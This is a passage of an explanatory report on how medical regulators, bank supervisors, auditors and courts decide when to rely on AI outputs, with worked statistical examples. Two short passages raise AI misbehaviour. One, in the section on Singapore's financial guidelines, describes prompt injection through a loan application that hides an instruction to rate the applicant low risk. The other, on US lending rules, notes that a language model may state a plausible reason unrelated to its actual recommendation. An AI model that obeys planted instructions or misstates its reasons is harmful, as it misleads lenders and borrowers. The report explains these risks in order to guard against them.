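| People without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (90%) |
| People for whom the system gave a result | – | 819 of 852 (96%) |

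The system passed, but only narrowly on the first measure. The 95% confidence interval for the share of cases it flagged ran from about 82% to 91%, so its true performance could be slightly below the minimum. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease.

The system's moderate accuracy was enough for it to work without a human reader. A false alarm leads to an examination by a specialist, and a later screening can catch a missed case, since the disease usually progresses slowly. For patients who would otherwise not see an eye specialist, the alternative is no screening. The same accuracy would be poor for a system that ordered surgery, and even a more accurate system might need a human reader if its mistakes were harder to reverse.

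The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* covers only the detection of diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it, and the trial results apply to one model of camera. The FDA used its *De Novo* route, which is for new kinds of device with no close predecessor on the market, and put the device in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. A company with a similar product can now apply by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

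### Agreeing on updates in advance

The makers of IDx-DR made a new submission to the FDA for version 2.3, which the agency cleared in June 2022. They tested the new version on data from the original trial, and it performed about as well as the old one, according to Innolitics. Requiring a new submission for every significant update can discourage a company from improving its software.

In a *predetermined change control plan*, a company describes the changes it may want to make to its product, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA clears the plan along with the product, the company can make those changes without a new submission. A major change in intended use still needs one. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) that the first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

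In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The model handles only the conversation. A doctor sets the treatment plan, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from it. This prevents the model from miscalculating the dose, but the dose could still be wrong if the app recorded a patient's spoken blood glucose reading incorrectly.

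The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers to six categories of permitted change but lists only five:

- default values and clinical definitions, including the maximum insulin dose a doctor can set
- the insulin products the app recognises
- new dosing features, such as corrections before meals
- the design and languages of the app
- new ways of entering data

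After any of these changes, the app has to pass every automated test, keep a fixed method of calculating doses, and reproduce imported data exactly. Clinical experts also have to review the changes. Their review is especially important for new dosing features, because tests can confirm that software follows a rule even if the rule is medically wrong.

The summary never mentions a language model, and none of the categories it lists is a change to one, so it doesn't explain what the company would have to do if its supplier replaced the model behind the conversation. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked more generally how to handle changes that a model's developer makes without the device maker's involvement. One possibility it mentions is repeating the tests the device passed before going on sale.

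### A different line in Britain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has no equivalent of the independent-review exemption. Under its long-standing guidance, decision-support software is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even if it only calculates a dose, but usually not if it only provides reference material. A tool that recommends an antibiotic and shows its evidence could therefore be exempt from FDA regulation but count as a device in Britain.

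This doesn't necessarily make Britain stricter, because makers of devices in the lowest risk class can generally declare their own compliance without an outside body examining the product. The MHRA also runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, where it works with companies to find out how to test new kinds of AI device. In October 2026, American and British officials were both still developing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

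### Lighter rules or more evidence?

The FDA's discussion paper describes one possible system for generative AI. Companies would first test the finished product on a broad set of skills, somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. They would then confirm the results in increasingly realistic settings, starting with old patient data and, for some products, ending with a clinical trial. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency. The FDA stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, RAPS reports in *GenAI*.

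Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment, although it accepts that rules can be too lenient as well as too strict. Innolitics goes further and wants most evidence to be gathered after a product goes on sale. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while continuous monitoring catches problems nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, but its argument has some merit, and the FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

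The main safety objection is that monitoring after launch finds mistakes only once patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a tool gives dangerous advice to 1% of patients. A study of 300 people before launch would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If the company instead launched the tool to 10,000 patients a month and reviewed 5% of the cases, it would see about five dangerous answers in the first month. That is better evidence than the study would provide, but by then about 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. Launching first is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, such as one that suggests a cream for a rash, but not for one that decides whether chest pain needs emergency care.

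Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

The proposed trade also leaves out software that the FDA doesn't regulate. If a product meets the four criteria or falls under the January policy on single recommendations, its maker doesn't have to prove its accuracy to the FDA before launch or monitor it under the device rules afterwards. Gonzalez and Newberger advise device companies and think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety. They worry particularly about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.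 A hospital that buys such software has to test it or ask the supplier for evidence of its accuracy.

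## What do bank supervisors and auditors require?

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a bad year. Like hospitals, they can make bad decisions if they rely on software that nobody has tested properly. Bank supervisors call this danger *model risk*, the potential for loss when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misuses one that is sound. American regulators have issued guidance on some of these models since at least 1997. The FDA uses the same term more narrowly, for its rating of a model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision.

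In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while using a faulty risk model. The trading unit had recently adopted the model to estimate how much it could lose in a day. The bank's investigation found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved its estimate of volatility. The mistake made the unit's positions look safer than they were, though it didn't cause the whole loss.

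### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their first joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide, and too few independent people questioned those models.

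Under SR 11-7, banks were generally supposed to have each model validated by people who had not built or used it and had no stake in whether it passed. The validators examined whether the model's design made sense, compared its predictions with what happened, and kept checking that it still worked. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year.

The guidance called the broader principle *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst may be competent enough to find a serious fault in a lending model. But if she reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on loan volume, she may have little incentive to mention the fault and little power to get it fixed.

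### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management, with new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

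| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only a complex method of this kind, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Who validates it | Generally people who neither built nor use it | People with the right expertise. The rigour of the review matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
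| How often | A review at least once a year | Depends on the model, its purpose and how often it changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies still want effective challenge from people independent enough to be objective, but they no longer emphasise a separate team. This may help a small bank where only three people understand the model. It also makes it easier for a large bank to let the developers' colleagues validate its models.

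The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ties the amount of checking to a model's *materiality*, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. On purpose, models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements rank higher. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it is becoming material. A material model warrants rigorous oversight, particularly if it is complex or rests on many assumptions.

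A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model, it can start earlier, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether changes in its customers, products or markets have made the model less accurate. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The bank should still learn how the model works, have someone validate it, and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

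The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. Non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices.

### A sound credit model and a new group of borrowers

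An accurate model "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused", according to the agencies. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts whether salaried employees will default on a $10,000 loan. The bank earns $600 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on a default. Of the borrowers to whom the model gives a 4% chance of default, 4% do default, so the average profit on their loans is

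96% × $600 − 4% × $6,000 = $336.

The bank now wants to use the model for self-employed people. The model treats the last three months' income as a guide to the next year's, which works for a teacher but not for a decorator who has just had a busy spring. If 10% of the self-employed borrowers scored at 4% default, the average result is

90% × $600 − 10% × $6,000 = −$60.

On 5,000 loans, the bank would lose $300,000 instead of making $1.68 million. The model has not changed, and it is still as accurate on salaried borrowers as it was before.

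When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the agencies recommend that it consider analyzing the new use further and review its existing controls. A validator would start with the design and would probably notice the assumption about steady income. She would then check how past loans to self-employed people performed. The bank may have a few hundred of them, but if loan officers picked only the strongest applicants, those loans will make the model look better than it is.

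The bank could therefore begin with 400 loans. It should expect 16 defaults at a 4% default rate and 40 at a 10% rate. If it decides in advance to stop at 25 defaults, it has only about a 2% chance of stopping when the true rate is 4%, and it will almost certainly stop when the rate is 10%. In the bad case the trial costs $24,000. Borrowers also take time to default, so the bank should watch for missed payments in the meantime. If the model still ranks self-employed applicants in the right order, the bank may only need to recalibrate it for them.

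A very large bank might not make this effort. Loans worth $50 million are less than 0.2% of the assets of a $30 billion bank, so it could argue that its exposure is small. But 300 more borrowers than it expected would default, with lasting damage to their credit records. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences and measures exposure by how important the output is to the bank. It gives no separate weight to harm to borrowers, which is mainly a matter for consumer law.

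### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning models that predict defaults. If the bank replaced its credit model with a language model that read applicants' bank statements and estimated their chance of default, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the bank would be making the same decision.

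The boundary is less clear when a bank combines a language model with a statistical model. A language model that extracts terms from loan contracts, for example, is outside the guidance. But if the bank feeds those terms into a statistical model of future losses, the guidance covers that second model, and its validators have to consider the quality of its inputs, including any extraction errors.

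This exclusion may soon matter a great deal. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC wrote that banks may consider expanding their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). The OCC also warned in the report that these systems are hard to explain and that methods for validating them are still developing.

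Banks still have duties when they use excluded systems. Under the footnote, banks choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of these systems. Existing laws also apply. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* gives the example of a supplier's AI assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give their specific, actual reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complex model.

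This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because it can easily write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation. For example, if the refusal letter gives high credit-card debt as the reason, the bank could run the application again with the debt removed. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason is probably wrong. If the supplier won't allow such tests, the bank has good reason not to use the system for lending.

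Rules on customer data and suppliers also still apply. The agencies' supplier guidance dates from 2023. They proposed a replacement in September 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that they were still collecting comments in mid-November.

In April, the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI. Such a request lets agencies gather views before deciding whether to make rules. The promised request was still only a plan in June, according to The Daily Record (2026), and the agencies apparently had not issued it by early December.

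### Instructions for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order adopted for AI in general. The framework therefore isn't limited to systems that outperform people. The OCC (2026) considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

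The framework has sixteen components, including permitted uses, human oversight, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its consequences, the system's authority and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

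The OCC's framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises. With a *human in the loop*, someone approves an output before the bank uses it. With a *human on the loop*, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Monitoring can work for a system that answers customers' questions, but nobody can intervene in time if payments leave in a fraction of a second. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

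The OCC's framework for examiners doesn't create expectations for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. A sensible bank will probably read it anyway, since it lists what an examiner may ask about. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September.

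### Singapore includes what the US left out

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines in October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that the guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents. They take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions can introduce them in phases.

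MAS expects each institution to assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them from development to retirement, with more effort where the risk is greater. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that a supplier develops or operates (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The November 2025 draft proposed grading each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on the AI. It also named risks specific to generative AI, such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads (Techgoondu, *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector*, 2025). For example, a loan application might contain a hidden instruction to rate the applicant as low risk. Testing the model on past applications would not reveal this weakness if none of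 them contained such an instruction.

The guidelines are not law, and MAS doesn't fine institutions for departing from them. But how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. This gives them more force than the American guidance, though both leave institutions to work out most of the details.

### What auditors may rely on

Auditors give an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts contain serious misstatements. They can't check everything, so they have long had rules for relying on other people's work. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. An outside auditor who wants to use the work of a company's internal auditors must assess their competence and objectivity and test what they did. The outside auditor can't share responsibility for the opinion with the internal auditors.

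In June 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards to deal with *technology-assisted analysis*, the use of software to examine large amounts of electronic data. The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. They cover simple matching programs as well as machine-learning models, and are not specific to AI.

Suppose a company recorded 200,000 sales in a year and 100 of them were fake. An auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 3% chance of picking any of the fake ones. Software can instead compare every invoice with a shipping record and a payment. It flags 1,500 sales where the three don't match.

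The flags are useful only if the auditor follows them up. Under the amended standards, the auditor has to consider whether the flagged sales are misstatements, whether they reveal a weakness in the company's controls, and whether they contradict the auditor's earlier view of where the risks are. Assuming that most of the 1,500 are typing errors would not be enough.

The sales that match may be a bigger problem, because the records themselves could be false. An employee who invents sales and can also create shipping records and payment entries can make all three match. Under the PCAOB's standards, evidence from an independent, knowledgeable source is generally more reliable than the company's own records. The auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced, or the controls over them. If the shipping data came from a delivery firm but passed through the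 company's computers, the auditor has to understand how the company received and stored it, and then either check that nobody altered it or test the controls that should prevent this. These steps would still be necessary with a more capable AI system, since it would be reading the same records.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI in audit in June 2025. The guidance uses a hypothetical AI tool as an example and discusses what auditors should document, but it adds no new requirements. British standards already require records that would let an experienced auditor from outside the engagement understand the work and its conclusions. They also warn auditors about automation bias and make the partner in charge responsible for the quality of the audit, whatever tools the team uses.

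The FRC also reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools. The firms had processes for testing tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They could therefore have evidence that a tool worked as designed without knowing whether audits that used it found more misstatements. A firm could find out by planting errors in a copy of a client's accounts and comparing the number found by teams with and without the tool.

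### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Critics think the American bank regulators have left a dangerous gap. The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their use, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, a validator and limits on acceptable performance. AI agents often work in chains, each using the previous one's output, so an error can spread through several systems before anyone notices. State attorneys general want Congress to bring such systems under closer control, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

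The regulators reply that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. Bowman argued for adaptable guidance in her May speech (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), and the OCC calls its November framework a "living document". Harker (2026) adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

This reply is convincing about the details of testing. A rule requiring annual validation would make little sense for a model that its supplier replaces every few months, and a required benchmark could soon become too easy to be informative. The reply is much less convincing about basic responsibilities. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years because it mostly specified who should challenge a model and what authority they needed, not which statistical test they should use. The PCAOB's rules on evidence also don't depend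 on how a tool works. Singapore has shown that a regulator can cover generative AI in this way, but it plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), which suggests that the regulators are partly right about agents.

The exclusion also fits badly with the OCC's principle that consequences matter more than technology. Federal guidance covers how to validate a statistical model that a bank uses to approve loans, but a bank that uses a language model for the same loans has only general duties and a list of questions its examiner may ask. If validation is expensive, the bank has a reason to prefer the language model, which is harder to validate.

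Deleting the footnote would give banks a template but no new duty to follow it, because they can depart from the April guidance without supervisory criticism. To close the gap, the agencies would need a binding rule, which could be short. For any AI system that moves money or affects a customer's access to credit, the rule could require a bank to name a responsible person, have someone independent test the system on the bank's own cases, and repeat the test when the model or its use changes. These requirements would not become obsolete when new models came out.

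## When may lawyers and courts rely on AI outputs?

Lawyers are already bound by a rule that whoever signs a court filing is responsible for it, whatever software helped write it. But AI outputs also reach courts through judges and evidence, and different people have to catch the mistakes in each case. If a lawyer's brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the opposing lawyer or the judge can look it up. If a judge's ruling contains the same mistake, a party may have to appeal to get it corrected. If a party offers an AI output as evidence, jurors have to decide how much weight to give it, usually without being able to test it.

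### Lawyers preparing filings

The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules of conduct on which nearly every state has based its own. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", with an expert's help if necessary, and must check its output. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For example, ideas to consider need less checking than a statement of the law.

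In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she first compares some of the summaries with the contracts and finds them accurate, she may not need to read all the remaining contracts. The opinion doesn't specify how many summaries she should check. By the rule of three, if she checked 50 and found no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be almost 6%, or more than 100 wrong summaries in a set of 2,000. That may be good enough for estimating how many contracts are due for renewal, but not for finding the one that lets a customer cancel without notice.

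New York's courts adopted their own rule, Part 161, in March 2026. It took effect on 1 June and applies to all the state's courts, in civil and criminal cases, according to Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). Lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers and don't have to disclose it. Part 161 also contains a model rule that individual courts can adopt, with these conditions:

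- Anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a paper should understand what the tool can and can't do.
- They must review the paper carefully and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.
- Their signature certifies that the review took place, and a court can impose sanctions if it did not.

Mondaq points out that Part 161 creates no new duties. A signature already certified that a paper contained no false statements of fact or frivolous arguments. *New York Courts AI Rule Part 161 Effective Now* (Cohen, 2026) also notes that the rule covers only filings, so it doesn't govern AI outputs that a party offers as evidence.

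The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them when the court asked questions. *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules (Williams, 2026), reports that a database of such incidents had more than 2,293 entries by mid-2026. An error rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the count leaves out undetected fabrications.

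In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi decided in June 2026, a lawyer filed documents containing fabrications even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI outputs. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training courses on AI tools. A client harmed by such a mistake may also be able to sue for negligence.

### Judges and court staff

According to Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*, New York's October 2025 interim policy for judges and court employees describes general-purpose AI tools as "not suitable" for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. This applies to tools running on either public or private models. The policy treats translation and transcription as less sensitive than substantive legal work such as drafting.

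The court system's technology division controls which AI tools staff may use. Its approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task. The division can check a tool's security by examining where it stores documents and who can read them. But a secure tool can still invent precedents, so somebody has to compare its answers with the law to find out whether it is good at legal research.

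An advisory committee's guidelines let judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and recommend that judges independently validate any output before relying on it. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors after their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% reported using AI for legal research.

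New York's exclusion is simple to follow, but it isn't tied to a measured threshold, so a large improvement in general-purpose models would not automatically lift it. Fabricated citations are a weak reason to exclude a tool altogether, because a law clerk can look up every case. A better reason is that the tool may omit a case the court has to follow. If neither side's lawyers mentioned that case, the judge's own research is the last chance to find it before an appeal.

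### Rules that ask for missing error rates

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, examined every document that binds or guides people in the state's justice system on competence and verification when they use AI. The list has ten entries:

- the state's rule on lawyers' competence, with its comment on technology
- Opinion 512
- Part 161
- the interim policy for judges and staff
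- the annual report of the court system's AI advisory committee
- the state bar association's 2024 task-force report
- its 2026 report on AI and access to justice
- its 2026 ethics guidelines
- a 2024 opinion from the New York City Bar Association
- training materials for lawyers

Williams argues that together these documents require appropriate reliance, which a lawyer can't achieve without knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. The documents repeatedly call for such evidence. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. The access-to-justice report tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates. The bar association's ethics committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but still told lawyers to vet tools for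 reliability and accuracy.

Existing research covers only a few tools and tasks. An early study found that general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and a later one found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. Suppliers have since replaced the models in both studies. Neither study measured how severe the errors were or how easily a lawyer would spot them.

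In place of evidence, Williams finds, legal institutions rely on procedure.

| Substitute | Why Williams considers it inadequate |
|---|---|
| Written policies | They require verification without specifying how much a given tool and task need |
| Small pilots | The results stay private and soon go out of date |
| Human review | Reviewers can spot a fabricated citation but struggle with misinterpretations and omissions |
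| Specialists | They have no settled body of evidence to draw on |
| Local testing | Each organisation starts from scratch and uses different methods, so nobody can compare the results |
| Training | Instructors tell lawyers to learn a tool's limits but can't point to measurements of them |

The exception is *technology-assisted review*, in which software searches a large collection for documents that one side must hand over in a lawsuit. Courts have accepted it for over a decade because lawyers can measure how well it works. Suppose the software selects 10,000 documents, of which 9,000 are relevant, and discards 100,000. Lawyers read a random 1,000 of the discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, so the software probably missed about 1,000 in all and found about 90% of the relevant documents. This method of measurement works because the collection is fixed, a lawyer can classify a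 sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A brief has none of these advantages, and a single invented case in it can lead to sanctions.

Williams wants computer scientists and lawyers to gather the missing evidence together, using shared benchmarks for each legal task and software that lets an organisation test a tool on its own confidential files. Each result would list the tool's version, the type of document and the jurisdiction, because a tool that works well on short contracts from one state may fail on long ones from another.

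The study, which covers only one state, identifies what the documents call for but doesn't measure what lawyers do. *Withers* shows that a verification policy can fail, but nobody has counted the fabrications that such policies have stopped.

### Does checking every citation need an error rate?

A defender of New York's rules can reply that a lawyer who looks up every citation doesn't need to know how often the tool invents them, and for fabricated cases this is right. If a tool fabricated 1% of citations, independently of one another, a brief with 30 citations would have a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. At 0.1%, the chance would still be about 3%, so the lawyer would need to look up all 30 in either case.

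The reply is weaker when a cited case is real but doesn't support the brief's point. Someone has to read the case to find this out, and software can't yet do this dependably. In a 2026 benchmark that Williams describes, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into the citations in legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The systems reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The detector that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

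The reply fails for omissions, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research. Suppose the research takes six hours by hand, and checking the citations in an AI-drafted memo takes two. If the lawyer also has to spend four hours looking for missing cases, the tool saves her no time. Whether she can skip that search depends on how often the tool misses a case that matters. She might reasonably skip it if that happens in one memo in 1,000, but not if it happens in one in five. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may also check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results, but she can't judge that without some estimate of the error rate.

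Williams's criticism therefore applies whenever lawyers want to check only some of a tool's output, which is usually their reason for buying it. But Williams goes too far in arguing that standard statistical estimates are impossible because each generated document is unique. A firm can have experts grade a random sample of AI-drafted memos and estimate the share with defects, much as Reynolds's imaginary Ontario firm did. Grading enough memos is expensive, however. A lawyer working alone who tested 20 memos and found no defects could rule out only defect rates above about 14%, which is a strong reason for lawyers to pool their results.

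The duties that come with signing a court filing also bind people without lawyers, who are often the least able to check what an AI system tells them about the law. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. But low-income Americans get inadequate or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so for many of them the alternative to a fallible chatbot is no help. A free tool that checks whether cited cases exist would protect people without lawyers better than a warning to review AI outputs carefully.

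### AI outputs as evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness's opinion has to be reliable before a jury can hear it. If the expert used an AI system, the court can also examine how. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in a New York state court, a witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check a calculation of investment losses but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put a question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. The test showed that Copilot's answers varied, but it couldn't show whether any of them was right.

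The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. A more realistic example is testimony from a technician who ran a facial-recognition search but does not know how the software works.

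The federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to fill this gap. In plain words, if a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert, and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony, it has to meet the standards for experts. The party offering it must show that it is more likely than not that the output:

1. will help the judge or jury decide the case
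2. is based on sufficient facts or data
3. comes from reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

Suppose facial-recognition software wrongly matches only one in 100,000 pairs of different faces. If the police compare a blurred image from a shop camera with a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches, and more if that error rate was measured on clear images. The software might therefore fail the fourth test even if its low error rate is strong enough evidence of a reliable method to pass the third. Under the draft commentary on the rule, courts should therefore consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether its training data represent the relevant population.

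### Objections and delay

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts. Many concerned the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would include an ordinary computer printout. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

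A more serious objection was that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by letting parties present it without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If Bellin is right about the gap, Roth's answer is convincing, because the rule would add a test where there may now be none.

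The judiciary's evidence committee revised the draft to address several of these criticisms. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the output, but a party could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and present validation studies.

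On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to send the revised rule out for comment. It wanted technical experts to examine the draft first and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. It reported the decision to its parent committee in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect.

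The committee also asked the experts to consider *deepfakes*, fabricated recordings or images that a party presents as genuine. Courts normally admit a recording if the evidence would allow a reasonable juror to find it authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognises a voice may be enough. Under a draft Rule 901(c), a party that alleged a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

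The committee has held this draft back because few courts have faced the problem. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. Challenges therefore seem rare, but the survey would not capture a fake that deceived everyone in the courtroom.

The committee met with the experts on 15 October, according to LexVisio (2026). The discussions seem to have produced warnings but no rule. OpenAI cautioned that courts may have no reliable way to detect deepfakes, and Meta also raised concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

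Bellin instead proposes using the law of hearsay, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside the courtroom. The committee doubts that this would work, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. But if the hearsay rule is meant to keep out claims that the other side can't test, the fact that nobody can cross-examine an AI system is a reason to apply the rule.

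### England's presumption and the Post Office

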